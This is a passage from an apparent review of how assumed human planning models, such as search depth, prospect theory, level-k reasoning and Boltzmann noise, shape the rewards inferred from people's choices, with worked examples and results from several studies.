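| Replace the search with Monte Carlo tree search | Poor |
| Search every line to the same depth | Almost the same |
| Always do the same number of updates | Almost the same |
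| Keep a fixed number of moves at each point | Almost the same |

We can therefore infer from people's moves that they search, but not exactly how. The poor result for Monte Carlo tree search doesn't contradict the chess study, because the version tested here evaluated each position by simulating one game from it, whereas the chess version used a trained network.

In one position, the move rated best without search loses, while the full model's choice leads to a draw through a forced sequence of ten moves. People sometimes miss an immediate win or fail to block one because they overlook patterns. These are among the worst mistakes in the game, so a Boltzmann model that otherwise fits good play would predict that they are very rare.

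None of these variants is a Boltzmann model over the true values of moves, but another experiment comes close to testing one. Forty people each chose between two moves in 84 difficult positions. In half of the positions, the two moves were equally good by design. The search model, fitted to the same people's games, predicted 58.6% of their choices. An oracle that always picked the objectively better move, and guessed when the two were equal, predicted 3.6 percentage points fewer, or about 55%. A Boltzmann model over the true results would have the same top-1 accuracy as the oracle whatever its β, because it always gives the better move the higher probability. The oracle's score implies that when one move was better, people picked it only about 60% of the time.

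The fitted weights describe how players estimate the value of a position, but an analyst could easily mistake them for preferences. A player who puts a high weight on three in a row wants to win and thinks that three in a row helps. The objectively best weights predict people poorly, so players' estimates are partly wrong. An analyst who treated the weights as the reward would conclude that the player enjoys making lines, and would predict that they still want to make them in a version of the game where lines lose.

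### Depth, practice and time pressure

Van Opheusden and colleagues followed 30 people over five sessions. By the last session, the fitted search went about one move deeper than in the first, and players overlooked fewer patterns, but their pattern weights did not improve. Players gained 90 points on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength. The researchers attribute 36 of those points to deeper search and 46 to better attention. Search depth also increased with experience among 1,000 users of a mobile app, whose pattern weights started out worse than the first group's and improved.

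In another experiment, 30 people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. Fitted depth rose by about 0.6 moves between the shortest and longest limits, but people didn't play better. According to the model, they also overlooked more patterns when they had more time, which canceled out the benefit of greater depth.

Response times and eye movements support the idea that the model captures real search. The size of the model's search on each move correlated with how long people took (0.35), and the squares included in that search correlated with where they looked (0.54). The researchers fitted the model only to people's moves, not to either of these measures.

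The absolute depth is less certain. The model estimates that people look four to six moves ahead, which is more than they report and more than earlier studies found. One reason is that the model stops searching at random, often after its choice has settled. The estimates are lower when it instead stops once further search is unlikely to change the move. Depth was linked to playing strength in every variant of the model that includes search, so comparisons of depth between people are more reliable than the absolute estimates.

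*People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that search is much shallower when a game is new. In the study, 302 people played 41 board games against each other, nearly all of them unfamiliar. The study compared a model that looks one step ahead and chooses by a softmax with one that searches to a depth of about five. Over 9,892 moves, the one-step model's negative log-likelihood was 0.51 lower per move. It gave people's moves about twice the probability that random play would, while the deeper model gave them only about 1.2 times as much. Late in a game, when fewer moves remain, deeper versions predicted moves about as well as the one-step model.

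The deeper model also valued positions in a more sophisticated way, so the main comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth. It still shows the danger of assuming that a beginner searches like an expert. The one-step model described play best in about 90% of the games. The exceptions included tic-tac-toe, which most people already know, and games in which completing a line loses.

### What the search model misses

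A model can predict people's behavior better than its rivals and still miss much of what is predictable. In *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning*, Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma (2023) estimated how much the four-in-a-row model misses by training neural networks, a form of behavior cloning, on nearly 10 million games from the mobile app. They enlarged the networks until the predictions stopped improving.

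On held-out games, the best network had an NLL of 1.87 and an accuracy of 41.7%, compared with 2.17 and 34.9% for the search model. The NLL gap of 0.30 means that the network typically gave the player's move about 35% more probability than the search model did. Both models used one set of parameters for all players, so the network's advantage doesn't come from fitting individual habits. For the same reason, the search model's 34.9% isn't comparable with the 40.8% from the laboratory, where each person had their own parameters.

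To find what the search model lacked, Kuperwajs and colleagues looked at positions where its predictions differed most from the network's, and they tried three changes. The search model's worst predictions weren't a useful guide because many were for human slips that the network didn't predict either.

The first change added a bonus for opening in a corner, which people often do for no strategic reason, especially in the upper left. This helped slightly. The second gave immediate threats their own weight. Without it, the search model often discarded a move that would block an immediate loss because an attacking move elsewhere scored much higher, whereas people usually saw the danger. Together, these two changes lowered the NLL by 0.031. The third gave value to lines that no longer have room to win, which brought no further improvement.

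The best version therefore closed only about a tenth of the gap. The network shows that people's moves contain more regularity than the search model captures, but it doesn't show whether the remaining regularity comes from how they search, what they notice or what they like. For example, Kuperwajs and colleagues modeled the corner openings by adding value to the corners, but a habit of starting at the top left would produce the same moves.

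### Planning through familiar places

People can also save effort by planning in larger steps. Someone crossing a city may choose between walking and taking a taxi without considering every possible turn. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* models this by adding "options", which are familiar routines such as driving to work, to the ordinary actions. The person chooses among options and single actions by a Boltzmann rule and follows any chosen option until it ends.

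An observer sees only the individual steps. Three turns that lead to the office could be three separate decisions or one decision to go to the office, so the model sums the probabilities of all sequences of decisions that would produce the observed steps. With many familiar destinations, the number of such sequences grows exponentially.

Ignoring routines can lead to the wrong reward. Suppose a taxi driver reaches a passenger's destination by first driving to a familiar place next to it. An observer who assumes that the driver considers every turn separately may infer that the driver likes the streets along this detour. The paper's simulation placed such a driver on a small grid where up to five squares, unknown to the observer, carried no penalty for entry. The standard model, which ignores routines, gave the true reward a lower probability as trips were added. After five trips, that probability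 was less than 0.03, compared with 0.55 under a model that allowed for routines without specifying which ones the driver used.

The human test used Wikispeedia, a game in which players try to get from one Wikipedia page to another by clicking as few links as possible. A player heading for an obscure page may go through a familiar one, such as "United States" or "Europe", and work out the rest from there. The model had options for reaching the pages that players visited most often. On the training games, about 150 such pages gave the best fit, with a negative log-likelihood about half that of the model without options.

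In the held-out test, the models inferred the player's goal instead of predicting the next click. Given the first few pages of a game, they had to tell the real target from a randomly chosen page the same number of clicks away. Adding options raised average accuracy from 62% to 66%, compared with 50% for guessing. Because the game assigns the target, this is one of the few human tests that can check an inferred goal against the true one. The gain is modest, but it is a gain in inferring the goal, which better prediction of the next click would not guarantee.

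An earlier method by Robert West and Jure Leskovec, which relied heavily on the text of the pages, still predicted targets better than the hierarchical model. The hierarchical model ignores the text and calculates each page's distance from the target using the whole network of links, which no player knows. People probably choose many links because the topic sounds closer to the target, so a model of their search also needs their beliefs about pages they haven't seen.

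## Risky choices and one-shot games: where large datasets compare noise with bias

Search models explain why people miss a good option that lies several steps away. A single choice between two gambles with stated payoffs and odds has no later steps, so models of such choices can differ only in how they treat payoffs, probabilities and, in one-shot games, the other player. People can make these choices online in seconds, which lets researchers test the models on thousands of different problems.

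### Two explanations for caution

Expected utility theory values a gamble at V = Σ p_i u(x_i), where p_i is the probability of receiving the amount x_i and u(x_i) is what that amount is worth to the person. With softmax noise added, this is a Boltzmann model in which the reward can be a curved function of money. Prospect theory, from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, also distorts the probabilities and treats losses differently from gains. A common version is

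V = Σ w(p_i) v(x_i)

v(x) = x^a for gains and −λ(−x)^a for losses

w(p) = p^b / (p^b + (1 − p)^b)^(1/b)

When a is below 1, each additional dollar matters less than the one before. The person is loss-averse when λ is above 1. With λ = 2 and a = 1, for example, a coin flip that wins $150 or loses $100 has a value of 75 − 100 = −25, although it gains $25 on average. As in the maze models, values of b below 1 inflate small probabilities and shrink large ones.

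*When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of choosing between $100 for certain and an 80% chance of $130. People tend to take the $100. But the gamble is worth $104 on average, so a noisily rational person who values money in proportion to its amount would take the gamble more than half the time, for any positive β.

A curved value function can explain this, since the $100 is worth more than the gamble whenever a is below 0.85. Probability weighting can explain it too. With a = 1 and b = 0.7, an 80% chance counts as 68%, so the gamble seems to be worth only $88. An observer who rules out probability weighting has to conclude that this person values $130 less than 1.25 times as much as $100.

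A second choice can distinguish between the explanations. Suppose the same person chooses between a 25% chance of $100 and a 20% chance of $130. Both chances are a quarter of those in the first choice, so expected utility theory predicts the same preference for the $100, however curved the value function is. But with b = 0.7, the two chances count as 29% and 26%, so the options seem worth $29 and $33, and the person switches to the $130.

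### How much risk aversion one answer implies

*Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) reanalyzes an experiment from Zurich in which 179 people stated the certain amount that they considered as good as a gamble. For a 95% chance of 20 francs, worth 19 francs on average, the mean answer was 15.16 francs. If we treat that mean as one person's answer, the inferred curve depends heavily on the assumed weighting:

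| Assumed b | Weight given to a 95% chance | Inferred a | Implied value of a 50% chance of 20 francs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no weighting) | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.47 francs |
| 0.7 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 5.0 francs |
| 0.6 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 7.3 francs |

All three rows fit the original answer exactly. Without probability weighting, the person must be so averse to risk that they would sell an even chance of 20 francs for less than half a franc. With strong weighting, the value they place on money is close to proportional to the amount. Noise could also explain part of the result. Nobody could state more than 20 francs, so careless answers would mostly lower the average.

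Noise also makes it harder to infer risk aversion from choices. *Risk Aversion Reversals* (2026) proves that under the usual noise models and utility curves, for some choices, a more risk-averse person takes the risky option more often than a less risk-averse one. For example, when choosing between $100 for certain and a coin flip between $130 and $50, with β = 1, someone with a = 0.5 takes the sure amount 68% of the time. Someone with a = 0.1 is more risk-averse but takes it only 51% of the time, because the flatter utility curve also shrinks the difference in value between the options. The same observed choices can therefore fit two very different levels of risk aversion.

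### Theories compared on thousands of gambles

The largest comparison uses the choices13k dataset. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019) reports 242,879 judgments on 13,006 problems, with an average of about 16 people per problem. In one problem quoted by *SimBench* (2025), machine A has a 95% chance of paying $26 and otherwise loses $1, while machine B has a 95% chance of paying $21 and otherwise pays $23. Participants received a tenth of their winnings as a bonus.

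In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) analyzed 9,831 of these problems. They trained each model on about 9,000 and tested it on the other 1,000 or so, averaging the results over 50 runs. The models predicted the share of people who chose each gamble, and were scored mainly by mean squared error (MSE).

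The researchers let a neural network learn the best value curve and probability weighting instead of assuming formulas for them, so that each theory could fit the data as well as possible. They then removed restrictions one at a time. The next model allowed payoffs and probabilities to combine in any way within a gamble, and the last allowed the value of one gamble to depend on the other gamble.

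Each step lowered the held-out error, and the last step lowered it most. Peterson and colleagues also report accuracy, which here means how often a model predicted the more popular gamble:

| Model | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expected utility, learned value curve | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory, learned value and weighting curves | 82.33% |
| Mixture of theories | 84.15% |
| Unrestricted neural network | 84.81% |

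Adding probability weighting raised accuracy by less than one percentage point, even though it can greatly change the inferred value of money. The learned weighting curve was much closer to a straight line than in most applications of prospect theory. Peterson and colleagues attribute this partly to their wider range of problems, since classic studies used a few dozen gambles.

The ranking depended on how much training data the models had. Cumulative prospect theory, the usual modern version of prospect theory, ranks the outcomes and weights the chance of doing at least as well as each one. It beat the original version when trained on about as much data as earlier experiments had, which was fewer than 300 problems, but did slightly worse with the full dataset. BEAST, a psychological model that combines a gamble's average payoff with several kinds of mental simulation, led when data were scarce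 but fell behind the unrestricted network as the training data grew. None of 21 other well-known theories outperformed prospect theory.

The unrestricted network is hard to interpret, so Peterson and colleagues built the "mixture of theories" from familiar parts. It has two value curves, one of which is loss-averse, and two weighting curves, one of which leaves probabilities unchanged. Two small networks take both gambles as input and set how much of each curve to use. If every outcome of one gamble is better than every outcome of the other, the model skips this calculation and predicts that a fixed share of choices will be mistakes. The model's MSE was slightly better than the unrestricted network's, but its accuracy was slightly lower. When the researchers adjusted it to individual participants, its held-out MSE was 0.058, compared with 0.063 for prospect theory.

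The size and spread of the payoffs best predicted which value curve the mixture used. If the model is right, a person has no single degree of loss aversion, and a λ estimated from one set of gambles may be wrong for another. The result is also evidence against an assumption of both expected utility and prospect theory, that an option has the same value regardless of the alternative. *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) reached a similar result by searching for short formulas that fit choices13k. The search rediscovered expected utility and prospect theory, but its best formula used curves like those of prospect theory and then compared the gambles by their advantages over each other.

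### Different preferences or careless answers

Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, tested whether models trained on choices13k could predict choices in an earlier laboratory study, which had 446 participants and 150 problems. They also tested models in the other direction. These are the MSEs on held-out problems:

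| Model | Laboratory study | choices13k |
|---|---|---|
| BEAST | .0098 | .0253 |
| Network trained on laboratory choices | .0053 | .0277 |
| The same network with added noise | .0143 | .0153 |
| Peterson and colleagues' network, trained on choices13k | .0201 | .0133 |

Each network did well on the kind of data it was trained on and poorly on the other, so the much larger dataset did not produce a model of people in general. If 70% of people prefer a gamble and each person always gives the same answer, the share who choose it in a sample of 16 still varies by chance, and even a perfect prediction has an expected squared error of 0.013. The networks trained on choices13k may therefore be close to the best possible score on it.

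The two groups differed most when one gamble was clearly better, meaning that it was at least as likely as the other to pay any given amount or more. In the laboratory, 84% to 100% of answers favored the better gamble, compared with 62% to 97% in choices13k. Under expected utility theory, someone who always prefers more money to less would never choose the worse gamble, so these choices look like errors.

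Thomas and colleagues modeled the online participants by adding noise to the network trained on laboratory choices. In this model, 27.6% of participants guess, and the rest choose as the laboratory participants did but with their log-odds multiplied by 0.62, which has the same effect as reducing β by 38%. If 95% of laboratory participants would choose a gamble, the model predicts that 76% of online participants would. Adding this noise removed more than four fifths of the gap between the two networks on choices13k, with only two parameters fitted to the online data.

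An analyst who applied the laboratory noise level to the online answers would underestimate the difference in value between the gambles. A 76% majority has only 40% of the log-odds of a 95% majority, so the inferred difference would be only 40% as large. Peterson and colleagues' ranking still holds for the people they tested, and they replicated their main findings with 1,000 new problems and new participants. But the new participants answered a similar survey, and the flexible models may have partly learned how inattentive people fill in online surveys.

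### Predicting an opponent

In a one-shot game, the player also has to guess what someone else will do. The simplest games have two players who choose at the same time, and a table gives the payoffs. In this example, the first number in each cell is the player's payoff in cents and the second is the opponent's:

| | Opponent chooses C | Opponent chooses D |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses A | 30, 10 | 10, 20 |
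| Player chooses B | 20, 10 | 14, 20 |

In a Nash equilibrium, each player chooses the best response to the other's choice. The opponent always earns more from D, so the player should choose B.

In level-k models, people reason only a limited number of steps about each other. A level-0 player chooses at random. A level-1 player assumes the opponent is at level 0 and therefore chooses A, which yields 20 on average, compared with 17 for B. A level-2 player assumes the opponent is at level 1, expects the opponent to choose D, and therefore chooses B. In the cognitive hierarchy model, a level-2 player instead expects a mixture of level-0 and level-1 opponents.

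A quantal response is a Boltzmann choice based on expected payoffs. In a quantal response equilibrium, both players choose this way and both correctly anticipate how noisy the other is. Quantal responses can also replace the perfect best responses in level-k and cognitive hierarchy models. With β = 0.2 per cent of payoff, the models predict the following:

| Model | Probability that the player chooses A |
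|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 0 |
| Quantal response equilibrium | 0.39 |
| Level 1 with quantal responses | 0.65 |
| Level 2 with quantal responses | 0.39 |
| Level 2 in a cognitive hierarchy with quantal responses | 0.51 |

The last row is for a player who believes that 47% of opponents are at level 0. The equilibrium and level-2 predictions are the same only because the opponent's best choice doesn't depend on what the player chooses.

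Suppose an observer sees a level-1 player choose A 65% of the time and assumes that the player expects D. Under that assumption, choosing A gives up 4 cents, so with β = 0.2 the observer must infer that A carries a hidden bonus of 7 cents. In fact, the player cares only about the stated payoffs and has made a poor guess about the opponent.

### Why noise and limited reasoning work best together

Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, pooled ten experiments with 142 games and 13,863 choices. They held out whole games, using tenfold cross-validation repeated ten times. The score is the likelihood of the held-out choices relative to a uniform guess, expressed as a power of ten:

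| Model | Parameters | Power of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive hierarchy with perfect best responses | 1 | about 90 |
| Quantal level-k, levels 0 to 2 | 5 | 108.7 |
| Quantal cognitive hierarchy | 2 | 110.5 |
| Best variant, quantal level-k with levels 0 to 3 | 7 | 113.5 |

These powers are so large because they come from multiplying the probabilities of many choices. The researchers averaged the score over test sets of about 1,400 choices, so an exponent of 110.5 is an NLL improvement of about 0.18 per choice. Most of the games had three actions, for which a uniform guess has an NLL of 1.10. The two-parameter model's lead over quantal level-k is only about 0.003 per choice.

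Quantal response equilibrium and the models of limited reasoning each beat the other on about half of the experiments, which suggests that they capture different things. In quantal response equilibrium, people make mistakes more often when the mistakes lose them less payoff, but they anticipate their opponents correctly. Standard level-k and cognitive hierarchy models allow people to misjudge their opponents, but the errors people make in these models don't depend on how much payoff they lose. A model with both features can represent a player who misjudges the opponent and is also careless when little is at stake.

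Nash equilibrium predicted choices poorly even with random errors added. In 82% of the games, people took actions that every Nash equilibrium ruled out. In the fitted model, random choice accounted for well over half of the prediction.

In the fitted quantal level-k model, level-2 players appeared to think that level-1 players had a β of 0.05, although the fitted value was 0.16. Wright and Leyton-Brown suggest that the low figure stood in for an expectation that some opponents choose at random, which players have in the cognitive hierarchy model. Building that expectation into quantal level-k let them drop three parameters and predict slightly better. They recommend this two-parameter version because its predictions are also more stable than the best variant's.

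Even this model puts a third of people at level 0. *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games* (2016) points out that any such model depends on what level-0 players do, since the higher levels build on it. If level-0 players follow a simple rule instead of guessing, the inferred preferences could change too. For example, someone who always picks the row with the largest possible payoff would look risk-seeking to an observer who assumed they weighed every outcome.

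The study also shows why held-out data matter when models are this similar. A model's rank on the training games matched its rank on the test games only 45% of the time. One version of quantal level-k came fifth in training and fourteenth in testing.

### Noise that changes with the game

For *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (2025), Zhu, Peterson and colleagues collected 93,460 choices from 4,673 people in 2,416 games with two actions per player. Each person played 20 games against different opponents and saw no results until the end. The models predicted the share of people choosing each row in held-out games.

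The researchers used a neural network as the upper benchmark and random play as the lower one. A model's "completeness" is how far it gets from the lower to the upper. The preprint, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024), lists the errors:

| Model | MSE | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | .0875 | 0% |
| Nash equilibrium | .1625 | 22% |
| Level 1 with noise and risk aversion | .0218 | 82% |
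| Level 2, also with beliefs about the opponent's noise | .0182 | 86% |
| Quantal response equilibrium with the same additions | .0183 | 86% |
| Level 2, both kinds of noise vary with the game | .0109 | 96% |
| Noise and depth of reasoning all vary with the game | .0096 | 97% |
| Neural network | .0073 | 100% |

Nash equilibrium predicts behavior much worse than random play does, as measured by squared error. Its completeness is positive only because the researchers scored it on a different measure, the share of variation explained (R²).

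Level-2 reasoning and equilibrium predict equally well here once players can misjudge how noisy their opponents are. The comparison is therefore evidence that players hold false beliefs about their opponents, but it doesn't show that they stop reasoning after two steps.

Letting the parameters vary with the game closed almost four fifths of the gap between the level-2 model and the neural network. Nearly all of this improvement came from letting the noise vary, and letting the depth of reasoning vary too added only one percentage point. The player's own noise mattered more than beliefs about the opponent's noise. In a second experiment with 500 new games and 1,008 new people, the fully flexible model had an MSE of .0081, against .0160 for the level-2 model with fixed parameters.

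Zhu and colleagues interpret the varying noise as a sign that some games are harder than others. They built a difficulty index from features such as the number of reasoning steps a game requires and whether one outcome is best for both players. In the second experiment, people took longer over games with a higher index (correlation 0.23) and were less sure of their answers (0.24). These correlations support the interpretation but are weak, and the features explained only a third of the variation in noise.

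Letting noise vary freely can also hide mistakes in the reward. With a suitable β for each game, the model can match a majority of any size as long as it predicts which row is more popular. The strongest predictor of noise was how far the player's highest possible payoff exceeded the opponent's. The model's reward counts only the player's own points, so anyone who gave up points to help a less fortunate opponent would look noisy in games where this gap is large. A model with a reward for fairness might need less noise to predict the same choices.

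### Robots that expect caution

Kwon and colleagues used prospect theory to model people who share a road or a table with a robot. In their first study, 30 people imagined driving a rental car toward a yellow light. Accelerating risked a $500 ticket if the light turned red, and stopping meant a fine for returning the car late. Most people stopped in every version of the question, even when the chance of a red light was only 5% and accelerating was the better choice on average.

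The researchers compared each model's predicted shares with the real ones using the logarithm of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, where lower is better. The risk-aware model averaged −5.7 and the noisily rational model −3.3. The models did not differ significantly when the chance of a red light was 95%, because most people then made the choice that was better on average.

In the second study, 50 people chose which tower of cups to build with a robot arm. A stable tower earned 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 points if it stood, but it collapsed 80% of the time, so it averaged 21. Most people chose the stable tower, and the risk-aware model scored −8.7, against −1.3 for the noisily rational model. The noisily rational model can't predict this majority, because any positive β favors the unstable tower. Its closest prediction is an even split, at β = 0.

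Both results measure fit, because Kwon and colleagues scored the models on the same choices they had used to fit them. The risk-aware model also had six parameters, while the other model had one. The very small p-values don't fix these problems, since they appear to come from comparing 30 sampled parameter settings per model rather than people.

A laboratory study with ten people is closer to a real test, because the robot was already using both models when participants began practicing. Participants built the stable tower in 75% of trials, and the noisily rational robot often reached for the cup they wanted. They finished faster with the risk-aware robot (p < .05). Its arm also moved a shorter distance, although the statistic for this difference (t = 2.24 with 9 degrees of freedom) falls just short of significance in a two-sided test.

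These studies favor a risk-aware model over one that values points at face value, but they don't show that the robot needs prospect theory. Expected utility with only slight curvature (a just below 0.97) also makes the stable tower the better choice. Probability weighting makes the unstable tower more attractive, because with b = 0.7 the 20% chance of success counts as 26%. At the yellow light, the same weighting turns a 5% chance of a ticket into 11%, which could help explain why people stop.

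## How the assumed planner changes the inferred reward, and why better prediction need not mean a better reward

The same choice can often come from a preference or a mistake, as with the driver at the yellow light. In the extreme case, no amount of observed behavior is enough to distinguish the two.

### A reward and a planner with reversed signs

Suppose a commuter values the train at 3 and the bus at 1, and chooses by the Boltzmann formula with β = 1. The commuter takes the train 88% of the time. Now suppose the commuter values the train at −3 and the bus at −1, with β = −1, and so tends to pick the worse option. The commuter still takes the train 88% of the time. The two accounts give the same probability for every possible choice, so they get the same held-out score on any data. But a friend who wanted to help would buy a rail pass under the first account and a bus pass under the second.

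Armstrong and Mindermann prove this for planners in general. For any planner p, they define a reversed planner −p, which acts on a reward R as p would act on −R. The pair (−p, −R) then produces the same policy as (p, R).

Some pairs of planner and reward can fit any behavior. One combines a reward of zero everywhere with a planner that ignores the reward and outputs the observed policy. Another combines a greedy planner, which considers only the immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does in each state and 0 for everything else.

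A preference for simple explanations doesn't help identify the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest program that describes them. A program for a sensible pair can run the planner on the reward to get the policy, and a few more lines turn that policy into one of the empty explanations, so these are never much longer than the simplest pair that fits. Reversing the signs also adds almost nothing to a program's length. The proof assumes a programming language that can express these steps briefly, since a contrived language could make any chosen pair the shortest.

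Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, on informal grounds, that the planner-reward pair we would endorse is much more complex than the empty ones. For example, it would have to specify how much an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is smaller for wine.

### Assumptions that settle the sign

People often agree about what someone wants and when that person is making a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions, which they call "normative assumptions", that don't come from observing behavior. The requirement that β be positive is an example of such an assumption.

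We can also settle the sign by using a task whose rewards we know. Suppose someone pays the commuter $3 per train trip and $1 per bus trip, and the commuter usually takes the train. If the commuter wants money, β must be positive. If the commuter also plans the same way on unpaid trips, we can work out the sign of the rewards on those trips. Shah and colleagues call this second assumption strong in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, because people may use different rules of thumb in different tasks.

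Watching several people who share a reward, or one person in several environments, narrows down other unknowns but not the sign of the reward, because reversing both the reward and the planner for everyone leaves every prediction the same. We can rule out the reversed version by assuming that people are reasonably good at getting what they want, the other assumption Shah and colleagues test.

Knowing about human biases helps us infer a person's reward if we pick the right bias. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated the work. An observer who blames hyperbolic discounting instead might conclude that the student enjoys writing late into the night.

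### Which errors the Boltzmann model tolerates

Even when the sign of the reward is settled, the planner model will be wrong in other ways. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identify which errors still leave a usable reward. They count an inferred reward as usable if it has the same best policies as the true reward or, under a stricter standard, if it ranks all policies in the same order.

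The Boltzmann model meets the lenient standard whenever the person takes every action at least occasionally and the best action most often. Suppose three restaurants are worth 10, 6 and 0 to someone who visits them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. No value of β produces these percentages. An observer who assumes β = 1 infers values of 0.92, 0.41 and 0, and still identifies the favorite correctly.

The same observer can fail the strict standard. A coin flip between the first and third restaurants is worth 5 to this person, less than the second restaurant's 6. Under the inferred values, the flip is worth 0.46 and the second restaurant 0.41, so the observer would choose the flip. Skalse and Abate prove that a wrong β is the only error in the Boltzmann model that always passes the strict standard. The maximum-entropy model likewise tolerates only a wrong noise level, and a model of perfect planning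 tolerates no error under either standard.

The lenient result covers many forms of noise but few of the biases in earlier sections. Someone with a short horizon may go to the wrong room first on most trips through a maze, and a procrastinator puts off work on most days. Their most common action is not the best one, so the theorem gives no guarantee for an observer who treats them as Boltzmann-rational.

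### Small errors in discounting and dynamics

None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor. Suppose a person can go straight home, which is worth 0, or collect a parcel on the way. Queueing for the parcel is worth −8, and having it is worth 10 one step later. If the person's discount factor is 0.9, collecting the parcel is worth −8 + 0.9 × 10 = 1.

An observer who sees how often the person takes the detour can work out that the detour is worth 1. But if the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.95, values of −94 for the queue and 100 for the parcel also fit, because −94 + 0.95 × 100 = 1. Under the person's actual discount factor of 0.9, those values make the detour worth −94 + 0.9 × 100 = −4, so going straight home would be better.

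In their later work on sensitivity, Skalse and Abate prove that a nearly correct discount factor doesn't guarantee a nearly correct reward. They had expected in 2023 that it would give one. They measure the distance between two rewards from 0, when the rewards rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. If the assumed discount factor is wrong by any amount, the standard models can't guarantee a distance below 0.5, which is about the distance between two unrelated rewards. In the parcel example, an observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.901 instead of 0.9 could infer −1,801 for the queue and 2,000 for the parcel, and would again recommend going straight home.

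The same result holds when the observer is wrong about the dynamics. Suppose a person who steps right on icy ground moves straight right, up and right, or down and right with equal probability. An observer who thinks the ground is firm infers that moving straight right is worth 1. The observer's model never produces diagonal moves, so they could have any value. If the observer gives each diagonal move −2, a step right on the ice is worth (1 − 2 − 2)/3 = −1 on average, so the inferred reward penalizes the step the person chose.

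These worst-case theorems show that some badly wrong reward fits the behavior, but an algorithm may well choose a better one. Limiting the possible rewards can also help. If every reward in the parcel example must lie between -10 and 10, an error of 0.05 in the discount factor changes the detour's value by at most 0.5, too little to reverse the recommendation. But as Skalse and Abate note, such a limit is safe only if the true reward lies within it.

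They also prove that small errors in measuring behavior can be just as harmful. If someone takes one of two routes 51% of the time but the observer estimates 49%, the observer infers the opposite preference. The result holds for every model in which the policy changes smoothly with the reward, including the Boltzmann model.

### Simulated people whose rewards are known

Simulations can measure how much assuming the wrong planner reduces the accuracy of inference for typical rewards. Chan and colleagues generated 20 random environments in which three of the ten states carried rewards. Each reward had four possible values, giving 64 combinations. An observer watched a simulated person take up to 30 actions and assigned a probability to each combination. The score was the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true combination. An observer who started with all 64 equally likely and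 learned nothing would score ln 64 = 4.16.

In simulations by Chan and colleagues, an observer who assumed Boltzmann noise could do worse than by learning nothing when the person had a systematic bias. The paper plots these losses without listing their values, but a small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a person values a distant reward at 2 more than a nearby one. The person doesn't plan far enough ahead to consider the distant reward, and goes to the nearby one three times. An observer starts with even odds on which reward is worth 2 more. If the observer assumes full foresight with β = 1, each trip multiplies the odds in favor of the nearby reward by exp(2) = 7.4. After three trips, the observer gives the true preference a probability of about 1 in 400. The observer's loss, the negative log of that probability, has risen from 0.69 to 6.0.

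In many cases, an observer that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength inferred a better reward than one that assumed Boltzmann noise. Mistaking a fixed planning horizon for steep discounting, or the reverse, was also less harmful than assuming no shortsightedness.

An observer can learn more about the reward from a biased planner than from a perfect one, if the observer models the bias correctly. Chan and colleagues simulated drivers merging into traffic and gave them four possible weights on speed, so an observer who learned nothing would have a loss of ln 4 = 1.39. When the observer knew the planning horizon, the loss was 0.69 for drivers who planned three steps ahead, 0.82 for five steps and 1.38 for seven. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same whatever their weight on speed.

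A second inference method had the unusual advantage of starting its search from the true reward. The reward it inferred from the seven-step drivers had a similarity of only 0.35 to the true one, where 1 is a perfect match. Yet a car that followed the inferred reward achieved 86% of the possible improvement over driving straight ahead at constant speed. Good performance in one task is therefore weak evidence that a reward is correct.

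### When the best predictor learns the worst reward

Shah and colleagues compared assuming a planner with learning one. They simulated twelve kinds of people moving around 14-by-14 grids. Six were a perfect planner, a naive hyperbolic discounter, a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a person with a short horizon, and two people who were overconfident or underconfident about where their moves would lead. The other six were noisy versions of these.

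The learned planner was a neural network that took in a grid and a reward and returned a policy. In one version, the researchers trained it on 7,000 policies with known rewards, then used it to infer the rewards behind 1,000 more. In another, no human rewards were known, so they first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner. To score an inferred reward, they computed the best policy for it and measured how much of the maximum true reward that policy earned. They also used the inferred reward and planner together to predict the person's moves when the walls changed but the rewards stayed the same.

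| Method | True reward earned, average of all 12 | True reward earned, perfect planner | Moves predicted, perfect planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes perfect planning | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann noise | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Planner learned from known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Both learned, starting near perfect planning | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
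| Both learned, from a random start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |
| Exact planning algorithm | 71.9% | 98.1% | 25.7% |

For a perfect planner, the method that predicted best, the network with a random start, earned 2.6% of the true reward, while the method that predicted worst, the exact algorithm, earned 98.1%. The network's planner could compensate for any error in its reward, so the two predicted well together even though the reward was useless to any other planner. The exact algorithm inferred almost the right reward but often predicted the wrong move. Shah and colleagues note that several moves are often equally good in these grids, so a method with the right reward can still predict a different move from the one the person makes.

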